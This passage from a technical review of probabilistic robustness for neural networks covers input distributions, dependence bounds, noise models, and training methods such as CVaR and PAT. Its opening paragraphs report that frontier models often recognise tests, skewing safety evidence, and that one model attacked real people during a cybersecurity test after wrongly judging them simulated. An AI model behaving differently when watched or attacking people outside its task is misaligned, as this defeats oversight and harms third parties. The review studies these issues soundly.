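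Recent models often notice when they are being tested. Anthropic had a judge rate test transcripts of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 using readings from inside the network. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

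Suppose a model behaves perfectly in the 43% of test cases it recognizes as tests. Then only the other 57% provide evidence, and 2,995 clean results support a limit of about 0.18% instead of 0.1%. This limit still assumes that the other 57% are representative of real use. If the model mainly recognizes the most dangerous situations, the test could miss most of the risk.

Models can also mistake real situations for tests. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore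 recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

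## What the choice of input distribution assumes

A violation probability holds only for the stated input distribution, whether it comes from a proof or from samples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that work on probabilistic robustness has assumed a fixed, known noise distribution, although testers rarely know the real one. Mangal and colleagues also expect the distribution to be unknown in most cases, and suggest proving the property for a standard distribution instead, which they think still gives useful information about the network. How useful it is depends on how much the violation probability can change when the real distribution differs from the standard one.

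### Dependence between inputs

In the running example, violations occur where x₁ + x₂ > 1.8, which happens 2% of the time if the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A tester who checks each input separately and finds that both are uniform still can't calculate the violation probability, because it also depends on which values occur together. If the inputs come from two sensors that always give the same reading, a violation occurs whenever x₁ is above 0.9, which is 10% of the time. If x₂ is always 1 − x₁, the sum is always 1 and no violation occurs.

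The violation probability cannot exceed 20%, however x₁ and x₂ depend on each other. Since x₂ is at most 1, a violation needs x₁ > 0.8, and a uniform x₁ is above 0.8 exactly 20% of the time.

We can get close to this ceiling by pairing each large x₁ with an x₂ that is just large enough. Let x₂ = 1.81 − x₁ when x₁ is above 0.81, and x₂ = 0.81 − x₁ otherwise. Then x₂ is still uniform, and the sum is 1.81 in 19% of draws. Using 1.801 and 0.801 instead gives 19.9%.

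The probability can't reach exactly 20%. If it did, every input with x₁ > 0.8 would be a violation, and so would every input with x₂ > 0.8, so the two conditions would always occur together. Over the violations, x₁ and x₂ would then each average 0.9, and their sum would average 1.8. That is impossible, because every violation has a sum above 1.8.

The ceiling is a special case of an answer to a question by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who asked what the distributions of two variables reveal about the distribution of their sum. For any number a,

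P(x₁ + x₂ > z) ≤ P(x₁ > a) + P(x₂ > z − a)

because the sum can exceed z only if x₁ exceeds a or x₂ exceeds z − a. The best bound comes from the a that makes the right-hand side smallest. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, prove that nobody can improve this bound without knowing more about the dependence. They also show that some joint distribution always reaches it if at least one variable is discrete. On the two-decimal grid used earlier for counting, 20 of the 101 values of x₁ are above 0.8, and pairing them with x₂ = 1.81 − x₁ gives a violation probability of exactly 20/101, or 19.8%.

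| Dependence between two uniform inputs | Correlation | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1 − x₁ | −1 | 0% |
| Independent | 0 | 2% |
| Equal in half of all draws, otherwise independent | 0.5 | 6% |
| Always equal | 1 | 10% |
| x₂ = 1.81 − x₁ above 0.81, 0.81 − x₁ below | −0.08 | 19% |

Measuring the correlation doesn't solve the problem, because the last row has almost the same correlation as independent inputs but more than nine times as many violations.

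The methods described earlier commonly assume that the components of the input vary independently. PROVEN needs this assumption to apply Hoeffding's inequality, and the usual noise models for images change each pixel separately. But in real photographs, a change in lighting or camera shake affects many pixels at once.

### Which inputs can occur

The violation probability depends on the distribution's support, which is the set of inputs it allows. In the running example, if the sensors can read up to 1.1 instead of 1 and inputs are uniform over the larger square, the probability rises from 2% to 6.6%.

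Including impossible inputs can make a network look safer than it is. If the two readings never differ by more than 0.2, only 36% of the square is possible. That part contains the whole violating corner, so the violation probability is 0.02/0.36, or 5.6%. Boetius and colleagues show how PV, their branch-and-bound algorithm for probabilities, can handle linear constraints of this kind. It bounds the probability that an input satisfies the constraints and causes a violation, then divides by the probability that an input satisfies them.

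For image noise, the support is usually a norm ball, and ordinary disturbances can fall outside it. Wang and colleagues tested ResNet18, a common image classifier, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. It kept 97.21% of its original accuracy under uniform noise of up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel, but only 73.65% under motion blur at the mildest test setting. On the 200-class Tiny ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 95.17% and 33.78%. Blur can change a pixel next to a sharp edge by far more than 16 steps, so a certificate for the norm ball doesn't cover it.

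### Noise that depends on the input

Many noise models add the same kind of noise to every input. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable for constant background vibration, but not for camera noise, which may be greater in the dark parts of an image, or for motion blur, which depends on how fast an object moves.

In the running example, suppose the true input is (0.88, 0.88). Its sum is 1.76, so the network's output is acceptable. If each sensor has an independent uniform error of up to 0.025, the measured sum exceeds 1.8 in 2% of cases. If the error can be up to 0.05, this happens in 18% of cases. A tester who measured the error on small readings and assumed it was the same for large ones could underestimate the violation probability by a factor of nine.

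### Conditions that change over time

Using a single distribution also assumes that conditions stay the same. If both sensors in the running example drift upwards by 0.05, a violation occurs whenever the original values add up to more than 1.7, and its probability rises from 2% to 4.5%. Samples drawn before the drift do not show this increase.

Averaging the input distribution over a long period can hide shorter periods when violations are more frequent. A violation probability of 2% over a year could mean 2% every month, or 24% in one month and none in the other eleven.

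Zhao says the right measure of reliability depends on the system. For an emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something triggers it, engineers use the probability of failure per demand. For flight control software, which runs continuously, they use failures per unit of time. To convert a violation probability per input into a rate, the tester has to know how many inputs arrive per unit of time. A network that processes ten images a second, with a violation probability of one in a million per image, has a violation about every 28 hours on average. This average holds even if violations aren't independent, but dependence determines whether they come one at a time or in runs, which matters because a car could probably ignore a violation on one image but not on thirty in a row.

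### Uniform in which units?

Using a count as a probability of failure assumes uniform inputs, and for continuous inputs even the meaning of "uniform" depends on the units.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the running example are the speeds of two vehicles, as fractions of the maximum. One tester assumes that the speeds are independent and uniform, and gets a violation probability of 2%. Another instead assumes that the vehicles' kinetic energies, which are proportional to speed squared, are independent and uniform. High speeds are then more common, and each speed has the density 2x from the earlier PV example. The second tester therefore gets 6.96%, although both can say they assumed only uniform inputs.

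A grid has the same problem, because points evenly spaced in speed are unevenly spaced in energy. The spacing doesn't affect a worst-case property, as long as the set of vehicles is the same.

### Distributions that a computer can handle

Computation also limits the choice of distribution. PV needs a formula for the probability of every box, which favours distributions with independent inputs and a few other families.

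The cost of more general dependence is easiest to see with a copula. This is the joint cumulative distribution function of the inputs after rescaling each of them to be uniform, so it describes their dependence and nothing else. For two uniform inputs with copula C, the probability of the box from (a₁, a₂) to (b₁, b₂) is

C(b₁, b₂) − C(a₁, b₂) − C(b₁, a₂) + C(a₁, a₂)

If the two inputs are independent, C(u, v) = uv, and the box where both are above 0.9 has a probability of 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.81, or 1%. If they are always equal, C(u, v) = min(u, v), and the same box has a probability of 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.9, or 10%.

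With two inputs, PV could use any copula that has a formula. With n inputs, the sum has 2ⁿ terms, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. Independence reduces the sum to a product of n factors, which is a good reason to assume it in a computation but isn't evidence that the real inputs are independent.

Sampling needs only a program that generates inputs, such as a detailed simulation of a camera in the rain. Nobody has a formula for the probability that an input from such a simulation falls in a given box. Users may therefore have to choose between a bound that holds with certainty for an unrealistic distribution and one that holds only at some confidence level for a realistic distribution.

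### Bounds when the dependence is only partly known

*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) avoids choosing a single distribution. It describes each input's distribution by a list of intervals, with lower and upper limits on the probability of each, and it also puts lower and upper limits on the copula. The bounds on the output hold for every distribution within these limits.

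If the dependence is completely unknown, the copula can be anywhere between max(u + v − 1, 0) and min(u, v). To get an upper limit on the probability of a box, the method uses the copula's upper limit for the two terms it adds and its lower limit for the two it subtracts. In the running example, every violation lies in the box where both inputs are at least 0.8. The limit for this box is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.8 = 20%, the same as the ceiling found earlier.

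Unlike in PV, smaller boxes can make the bound worse. With boxes of side 0.1, three can contain violations, and each has an upper limit of 10%. Adding these limits gives a bound of 30%, which is loose because they can't all be reached at the same time.

Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues calculate such bounds layer by layer, tracking the dependence between neurons instead of assuming that neurons in the same layer are independent. However, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, and they have not yet implemented the method. For sums of two variables, *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) extends the bounds to cases where the distributions of the individual variables may also be wrong.

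### Operational profiles

Software engineers have long used operational profiles to describe how often each kind of input occurs when a system is in use, a practice John Musa explained in a 1993 article. Zhao argues that a network's input and noise distributions should both reflect the operational profile of the whole system, and that the noise radius should come from the system's specifications. Engineers have to work out the distributions and the radius separately for each application.

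Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into small cells and estimate how reliably the network classifies inputs in each one. They then weight the cells by the operational profile. With fᵢ for the share of inputs that fall in cell i and vᵢ for the violation probability there, the overall violation probability is

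f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ

Their estimates come with confidence levels, and they demonstrated a prototype on simplified case studies.

In the running example, we can use the four quarters of the square as cells. All the violations are in the top right quarter, where they fill 8% of the area. If 25% of the inputs fall there, the violation probability is 2%. It is 0.8% if 10% do, and 3.2% if 40% do. A tester who measures vᵢ once can therefore reuse it for several applications with different profiles.

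This calculation assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each cell. If 10% of inputs fall in the top right quarter and all of those are in the violating corner, the violation probability is 10% instead of 0.8%. Smaller cells reduce this error but, like PV's boxes, become far too numerous when the network has many inputs.

### How errors in the distribution affect the result

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. A violation is an event, so

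|P(violation) − Q(violation)| ≤ d(P, Q)

where P is the true distribution, Q is the assumed one and d is the total variation distance. An error in the operational profile can therefore change the violation probability by at most this distance. A network with a 0.1% violation probability under Q could have one of up to 1.1% if the distance is one percentage point.

The actual change is often much smaller than the bound. Suppose 15% of inputs fall in the top right quarter of the running example, but the tester assumed 10%. If inputs are spread evenly within each quarter, the distance is 5 percentage points, but the violation probability rises only from 0.8% to 1.2%. The distance between the uniform speeds and the uniform energies is 36 points, but the violation probability changes by only 5. The bound is larger because all of the difference could fall on violating inputs.

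For rare violations, a bound on the ratio between the two densities is more useful. The density under uniform energies is never more than four times the density under uniform speeds. The violation probability under uniform energies is therefore at most four times the 2% under uniform speeds, or 8%, which is close to the actual 6.96%. Likewise, a violation probability of one in a million could rise to at most four in a million. But there is no such bound if the system receives inputs that have zero density under the assumed distribution.

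Estimating a whole operational profile to a small total variation distance takes a lot of data. For 10,000 equally common cells, reducing the expected distance to 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.6 billion recorded inputs. The estimate of the violation probability can be accurate with far fewer, because random errors in the fᵢ partly cancel out in the weighted sum. If the tester can recognize violations in recorded inputs, they don't need to estimate the profile, because independent recordings can serve as the random sample in the tests described earlier.

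More data doesn't correct a systematic error, such as recording only in summer. Zhao notes that most estimators of probabilistic robustness provide a measure of confidence, but that it is harder to carry that uncertainty through to a claim about the whole system.

### Searching for the worst distribution

Wang and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require choosing one noise distribution. For an image x with correct class y, their non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR) is the lowest probability of a correct prediction over a whole set S of noise distributions:

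NPPR(x, y) = inf P(h(x + ε) = y), over all distributions of ε in S

Here h is the classifier and ε is the noise, which always stays inside the norm ball.

The result depends heavily on S. The running example has no separate noise, so the table uses distributions of the input itself and gives the highest violation probability over each set.

| Set of distributions on the square | Highest violation probability |
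|---|---|
| Independent uniform inputs only | 2% |
| Density at most four times the uniform density | 8% |
| Each input uniform, with any dependence | 20%, approached but not reached |
| Every distribution | 100% |

In the last row, the worst distribution always chooses (1, 1). Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if S contains every distribution, NPPR is the same as worst-case robustness. Excluding distributions that always choose the same point usually makes no difference, because a narrow enough smooth density fits inside the violating region unless that region has no volume. Someone who wants an answer between the average case and the worst case therefore has to justify a restriction on S, which again requires some knowledge of the real noise.

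Their estimator searches for a harmful distribution by training a small neural network while the classifier stays fixed. This network takes features of an image as input and outputs a mixture of several Gaussian distributions. The estimator draws a low-dimensional sample from the mixture, smoothly enlarges it to the size of the image and maps it into the norm ball. Training adjusts the mixture to reduce the classifier's score for the correct class relative to the highest-scoring other class. The estimator then adds new noise from the trained mixture to test images that the classifier classifies correctly without noise, and reports the share of predictions that remain correct.

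For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, the results were:

| Noise | Predictions that remain correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 97.21% |
| Gaussian | 95.28% |
| Learned distribution | 76.29% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 0% |

The violation probability rises from 2.8% under uniform noise to 23.7% under the learned distribution. For all the other combinations of the four classifiers and three image collections, the result for the learned distribution was also between the results for fixed noise and for attacks.

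The choice of noise also changes which classifier looks best. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 does better than the larger ResNet50 under uniform noise (97.21% to 94.94%) but worse under the learned distributions (76.29% to 86.84%).

### Is the learned distribution really the worst?

Wang and colleagues describe their measure as conservative and say it addresses how robust a model is "at least". To answer this, they would need a lower bound on NPPR. Any particular distribution in S gives only an upper bound, because the search may have missed a worse one. The minimum is therefore no higher than 76.29%, but could be far lower.

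The estimate is almost certainly too high for the set S that Wang and colleagues define. Their definition requires only that the noise stay inside the norm ball, and AutoAttack found a harmful perturbation in that ball for essentially every image. Noise concentrated around these perturbations would reduce the share of correct predictions to about 0%. The estimate is so much higher because the estimator can produce only certain mixtures of smooth noise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the search to Gaussian mixtures can leave a gap, which they bound by the total variation distance between the worst distribution in S and the nearest available mixture. But if the worst distribution puts all its probability on one perturbation, its distance from any smooth mixture is 100%, the maximum, so the bound gives no information.

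Removing the step that enlarges the noise lowered the estimate for ResNet18 from 76.27% to 51.76% when noise could depend on both the image and its label, and from 64.88% to 36.92% when it could depend only on the label. Wang and colleagues left this variant out of their main experiments because it trained unstably and would be impractical for larger images. Those are reasonable grounds for preferring a search that takes less computation, but they are unrelated to which noise a camera produces.

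Even within the restricted family, the search doesn't seem to find the minimum. Noise that can depend on the image should be at least as harmful as noise that can't, because it is free to ignore the image. Wang and colleagues prove this for the true minima, but their estimates on ResNet18 come out in a different order:

| What the noise can depend on | Predictions that remain correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.25% |
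| Label only | 64.88% |
| Image only | 84.17% |
| Image and label | 76.27% |

The search that could use the image reached 84.17%, although it could in principle have reproduced the distribution that gave 73.25%, most likely because the optimization was incomplete. The paper's conclusion that stronger dependence "consistently leads to more conservative NPPR values" doesn't match these results, since the lowest estimate comes from noise that depends only on the label.

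Two other experiments suggest that the search stops too early. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, the estimate with a mixture of three Gaussians was 39% after 100 rounds of training, 31% after 300 and 25% after 500, and was still falling. The main experiments used 50 rounds. In the other experiment, Wang and colleagues ran the search with image features from ResNet18 instead of ResNet50, and the estimate for ResNet50 fell from 86.81% to 80.12%. Much of ResNet50's apparent advantage over ResNet18 therefore came from a less successful search.

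The paper's convergence theorem shows that the gradients become small on average, up to sampling error, which doesn't rule out these problems. The gradients can be small at a distribution that no small adjustment would make more damaging, even if a very different distribution would do much more damage.

The learned distribution can still show that a result under uniform noise is fragile. A tester who accepted a 3% violation probability can learn that another distribution in the same norm ball raises it to at least 23.7%, and can then check whether the real noise might resemble that distribution. Guaranteeing a minimum level of robustness would require a proof that covers every distribution in the set, as the proof of the 20% ceiling does for two uniform inputs.

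## Whether probabilistic properties match what people want from a network

Even a correct violation probability for a realistic input distribution may not measure what the people who rely on a network care about. Some argue that a few violations are tolerable in ordinary use because no adversary chooses camera noise, engineers already express many safety targets as failure rates, and group fairness is itself defined in terms of probabilities. How strong these arguments are depends on who chooses the inputs, how often the network runs and how much harm a failure does.

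### When nobody chooses the disturbance

Worst-case robustness makes sense against an attacker, but Mangal and colleagues observe that real inputs often come from non-adversarial processes. If a harmful perturbation hardly ever occurs, they think it may be acceptable for the network to fail on it. They also consider local robustness too weak in one respect, because it covers only certain norm balls, which people usually choose ad hoc.

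No useful classifier can be robust around every possible input. If we turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog through a long series of tiny changes, the label has to change at some step, so two almost identical pictures get different labels. Allowing a small probability of label changes avoids this problem. In the running example, suppose the two labels are "acceptable" and "violation", and we move each coordinate of a random point by a random amount of up to 0.01. Some nearby points still have different labels, but the label changes only about 0.13% of the time.

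Zhao makes a similar distinction for whole systems, linking worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety. However, one system can face both random disturbances and attackers. Suppose random disturbances cause a violation with probability 0.01%, and one input in 1,000 comes from an attacker who always succeeds. The overall violation probability is then about 0.11%, eleven times what it would be without the attacker, and most of the violations are deliberate.

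An attacker may not need any skill. Someone who tries 30,000 random perturbations has a 95% chance of finding a violation that occurs with probability 0.01%. They can then reuse the input that worked, so a failure that was rare in testing can become common once someone profits from it.

### Rare random errors and nearby adversarial examples

A network can classify almost every noisy copy of an image correctly and still have an adversarial example very close to that image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which gives the network 3,072 inputs. If we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input, the Euclidean length of the noise vector is almost always close to σ√3072, or about 55σ.

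Suppose the boundary between correct and incorrect answers is flat and lies at distance d from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. In any single direction, the noise is one normal variable with standard deviation σ, so the error probability is

P(error) = Φ(−d/σ)

If the error probability is 1%, the decision boundary is 2.33σ from the original input. A typical noisy copy is 55σ from the original and still classified correctly, while the nearest error is about 24 times closer.

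With σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. If the boundary depends equally on all 3,072 inputs, an attacker can reach it by changing each by about one step.

Making random errors much rarer moves the boundary surprisingly little:

| Error probability under Gaussian noise | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33σ |
| 0.01% | 3.72σ |
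| One in a million | 4.75σ |
| One in a billion | 6.00σ |

Moving the boundary as far away as a typical noisy copy would require an error probability of about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹.

Real boundaries are curved. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), by Nic Ford, Justin Gilmer and colleagues, accounts for this with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. The inequality implies that if 1% of noisy copies are errors, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. A flat boundary is the best case, because no other shape keeps errors farther from the typical noisy copy.

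The inequality does not guarantee that the original image is equally close to an error. If the errors were exactly the images more than 57σ from the original, about 1% of noisy copies would still be errors. However, Ford and colleagues found that in trained classifiers, the errors nearest to the original images were at roughly the distance that a flat boundary predicts.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 229 trained image classifiers, covering 7 image collections and 10 network designs. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 kept 97.64% of its correct answers under uniform noise of up to 8/255 per input, a radius of about 0.03, but its accuracy fell to 0% under AutoAttack.

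### Failure rates over many decisions

Safety engineers rarely require a failure probability of exactly zero. Zhao notes that standards such as IEC 61508 and DO-178C set acceptable risks according to how critical a system is. This is a good reason to prefer a violation probability to a yes-or-no answer. But a tolerance that seems strict for one decision can be far too loose for a system that makes thousands of them.

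A network that makes 10 independent decisions a second, each with a 0.01% chance of a violation, makes 36,000 decisions an hour, with 3.6 expected violations. Its chance of getting through an hour without a violation is under 3%. If every violation were dangerous, the 0.01% tolerance that Weng and colleagues used for their certificates would be unacceptable for this network.

Limiting violations to one every 10,000 hours would require a violation probability of about 2.8 in a billion per decision. Showing this with 95% confidence by plain sampling would take about 1.1 billion samples without a violation.

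A violation need not cause an accident, though. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, which may include backup components and human oversight. Suppose a vehicle brakes only if the network detects an obstacle three times in a row. If false detections are independent and each has a probability of 0.0001, three in a row will occur about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour.

This rule helps much less if the errors have a common cause. Low sun might produce false detections for a full second at a time. Ten false detections in a row every 2.8 hours also average 3.6 an hour, but the vehicle brakes for no reason each time. The tester therefore has to measure how long errors last or test the complete system over whole journeys.

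### Failures that an average hides

Suppose two networks that screen photographs of skin for disease both have a violation probability of 1% under camera noise. The first fails on 1% of the noisy copies of every photograph. The second fails on every noisy copy of 1% of the photographs and on no copies of the rest. Taking three photographs of each patient and using the majority answer reduces the first network's error rate to 0.03%. It doesn't reduce the second network's error rate, because that network gets the same patients wrong every time.

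Real networks can be closer to the second case. Zhang and colleagues report an average violation probability of 2.36% for the ordinary ResNet-18. The probability is at most 1% for 89.82% of images and above 10% for 4.96%. Their figures for various tolerances imply that this last group accounts for at least 47% of all violations.

Group fairness conditions such as demographic parity are averages too. Suppose a bank's network approves every young woman and every older man, and rejects every young man and every older woman. If the four groups are equally large, it approves half of the women, half of the men, half of the younger applicants and half of the older ones, so it satisfies demographic parity for both sex and age. The bank could check all four combinations, but with more attributes the number of combinations grows quickly and the groups become too small to give reliable estimates.

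### Tolerances, severity and risk measures

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, turn a tolerance into a goal for training. For a classifier h, an image x with correct label y and random noise δ, they minimize

E[ 1[ P(h(x + δ) ≠ y) > ρ ] ]

The inner probability is over the noise, and the outer average is over the images. The result is the share of images whose violation probability exceeds the tolerance ρ. Images with no violations can't offset an image with many, as they can in a plain average.

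This objective still treats every violation as equally serious. To see what that leaves out, compare the running example with a second network whose output is

y′ = y + 4 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.8)

Both networks exceed 0.3 on the same inputs, so each has a violation probability of 2% under uniform inputs. But the second network's output can reach 1.3, while the first's never exceeds 0.5. If the output were the force of a robot's push, the second network could injure someone whom the first might only nudge.

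For numerical losses, Robey and colleagues use the ρ-essential supremum, the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. This number does not depend on how large the losses above it are. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, does, because it is the average of the worst share ρ of the losses. For a loss L, its formula is

CVaR = min over α of { α + E[max(0, L − α)] / ρ }

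The ρ-essential supremum is one value of α that gives the minimum. For ρ = 2%, with each network's output as the loss, the measures are:

| Measure | Running example | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| ρ-essential supremum | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| CVaR | 0.367 | 0.633 |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 1.3 |

CVaR is never below the ρ-essential supremum, so a network with a CVaR of at most 0.3 would meet the 2% tolerance. CVaR is also more practical for training, because every loss above α affects the result.

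A risk measure can reflect the severity of a mistake only if the loss does. The CVaR training in PRBench uses cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Confidently mistaking one dog breed for another therefore has a higher loss than hesitantly failing to recognize a pedestrian. To make CVaR reflect harm, somebody has to decide how much worse the second mistake is.

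### Why tolerance costs so little accuracy

Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Robey and colleagues attribute this to treating all perturbations alike and so overcompensating for rare ones. They prove that, in the high-dimensional settings they analyse, a classifier that tolerates a few errors can be as accurate on unperturbed data as the best possible classifier. They contrast this with adversarially robust classifiers, which must give up accuracy.

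The flat boundary helps explain the difference. A network can classify 99% of noisy copies correctly with a boundary only 2.33σ from the image, but withstanding every perturbation as long as typical noise requires a boundary 55σ away, and there may not be that much room between two classes. Because a tolerance allows the boundary to be close to the image, it reduces accuracy only a little but also gives little protection against an attacker.

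Robey and colleagues' 2022 results looked promising. When they tested whether networks were robust to 99% of the points in norm balls around CIFAR-10 images, their method beat every alternative by six percentage points. They also reported that it needed considerably less computation than adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues later retrained networks with the CVaR method for PRBench, using the original 20 noise samples per image, and got a different result. Among images that each network initially classified correctly, 92.56% met the 1% tolerance after CVaR training and 98.01% after PGD training. PGD, or projected gradient descent, is the most common form of adversarial training. At each training step, it searches the norm ball for a damaging perturbation by repeatedly moving in the direction that increases the loss, then trains the network on the perturbed input. CVaR training took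 61 seconds per pass through the training data, and PGD took 30.

Twenty samples are very few for measuring rare errors. For any ρ of 5% or less, the CVaR of 20 losses is the largest loss. PRBench tests each image on 100 noisy copies, so an image with a true violation probability of 3% still has a 19% chance of appearing to meet the 1% tolerance.

### Which images count

PRBench's probabilistic scores include only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. This sensibly isolates the effect of noise, but it can make a poor classifier look excellent. A network that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is correct on 10% of them. Noise never changes its answer, so its probabilistic robustness on those images is 100%.

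To include accuracy, we can multiply each score by the share of images the network classifies correctly without noise. The product is the probability that the network classifies a random test image correctly both with and without noise. The table gives the published scores for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise, and the columns marked "calculated" give the products. "Noise training" means training on images with uniform random noise, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* proposed.

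| Training | Accuracy without noise | Published, radius 0.03 | Calculated, radius 0.03 | Published, radius 0.12 | Calculated, radius 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 47.07% | 44.6% | 0% |
| Noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 70.48% | 66.4% | 0% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 98.67% | 88.7% | 68.27% | 61.4% | 0% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 94.85% | 79.5% | 46.34% |

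At radius 0.03, PGD training is two points ahead of standard training on the published scores but nine points behind on the calculated ones. It prevents most of the errors that noise would cause, but it introduces many more errors on images without noise. At radius 0.12, it is far ahead on both scores, because noise of that size turns more than half of the standard network's correct answers into errors.

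The calculation also changes the comparison with CVaR training. The share of all test images that are classified correctly and meet the 1% tolerance is 83.2% for CVaR, slightly above the 82.2% for PGD but below the 85.2% for standard training and 89.4% for noise training. The six-point advantage that Robey and colleagues reported disappears.

Zhang and colleagues see a possible inconsistency in Robey and colleagues' code because it includes misclassified images. They argue that consistently giving the wrong answer is not meaningful robustness, and quote another paper's statement that a misclassified image should have a robustness of 0. That statement supports including these images, since scoring them as 0 would lower the average. Robey and colleagues' objective already does the equivalent, because it compares predictions with the correct label and counts a consistently wrong answer as a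 failure.

PRBench is also inconsistent on this point. Its accuracy under attack covers all test images, so the same table uses different sets of images for the two kinds of robustness. PRBench also reports that PGD's probabilistic robustness is 11.4 points higher on the training images than on the test images. Added to the test score of 99.63%, that would make the training score 111%, so the 11.4 points probably come from scores that include misclassified images.

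### Does probabilistic robustness need its own training method?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at probabilistic robustness, since adversarial training already improves it. This is reasonable for a system that must withstand attackers as well as noise. Noise training gives no protection against AutoAttack, while PGD training lowers accuracy by about 10 points but lets the network withstand the attack on 46% of images.

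If there are no attackers and the noise is small, noise training looks better than PGD training. At radius 0.03, its calculated score is about 10 points higher, and each pass through the data takes 3 seconds instead of 30.

Even PGD's lead at larger radii depends on the noise used to train the other network. Training with Gaussian instead of uniform noise raises the other network's calculated score at radius 0.12 from 66.4% to 79.6%, about the same as PGD's 79.5%. When the test noise is also Gaussian, PGD still leads at this radius, by 76.7% to 65.8%. The networks were apparently trained on perturbations of about 0.03, so the test noise is almost four times larger. Someone who expected noise this large in use would presumably train the network on it.

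Adversarial training is even harder to justify for larger networks. On ViT-Large, an image classifier with 307 million parameters, the calculated scores at radius 0.12 are 89.1% for noise training, 86.7% for standard training and 85.6% for adversarial training with PGD. The network had been pretrained on other images, which may have made it less sensitive to noise.

Some methods try to combine the two approaches. Zhao proposed finding the widest region of errors in the norm ball and training on the point at its centre, instead of on the single most damaging perturbation, with the aim of also correcting many errors around that point. In PRBench, a method based on this idea has a calculated score of 82.4% at radius 0.12 and 44.01% accuracy under AutoAttack, but each pass takes 160 seconds. A variant of PGD that chooses perturbations by how much they change the network's predicted probabilities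 does about as well, with 82.9% and 44.77%, and each pass takes 27 seconds. This supports the view that a separate method is unnecessary when both kinds of robustness matter.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, report better results from a new method, PAT. It generates adversarial examples with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step, and gives slightly less weight to the most extreme ones. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they compared it with several kinds of adversarial training, including PGD:

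| Training | Accuracy without noise | Probabilistic robustness, noise scale 0.1 | Probabilistic robustness, noise scale 0.2 | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.00% | 95.26% | 77.03% | 45.80% |
| PAT | 82.44% | 95.53% | 80.62% | 32.53% |

PAT gains 3.6 points under the larger noise but loses 13 points under attack. Even among adversarial methods, then, the best one for random noise isn't always the best one against attackers. This is some evidence against the suggestion in PRBench.

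PAT's advantage is less clear under smaller noise. Its probabilistic robustness is higher than its noise-free accuracy, so this score too apparently excludes images misclassified without noise. Multiplying the score by that accuracy puts clean logit pairing, an older method, ahead of PAT at noise scales 0.1 and 0.12 for both network designs and both datasets tested. Clean logit pairing trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and its adversarial version. At scale 0.2, PAT still comes first in all four comparisons.

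The theory behind PAT also points back to noise training. If a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. Markov's inequality then gives

P(violation) ≤ (average loss under noise) / 0.69

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* gives a bound of the same form, but states it using a measure of the difference between two distributions. Improving the bound means reducing the average loss under random noise, as noise training does.

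The algorithm that Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir ran is much closer to ordinary adversarial training. It multiplies each example's weight by e^(−0.001 × loss), so even a loss of 10, where the network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.005%, lowers the weight by only 1%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, removing the weights reduced one network's probabilistic robustness at scale 0.2 from 67.12% to 63.98%, but the other network's barely changed, from 59.78% to 59.83%. A 1% change in weight seems too small to cause the three-point drop, which may partly reflect random variation between training runs.

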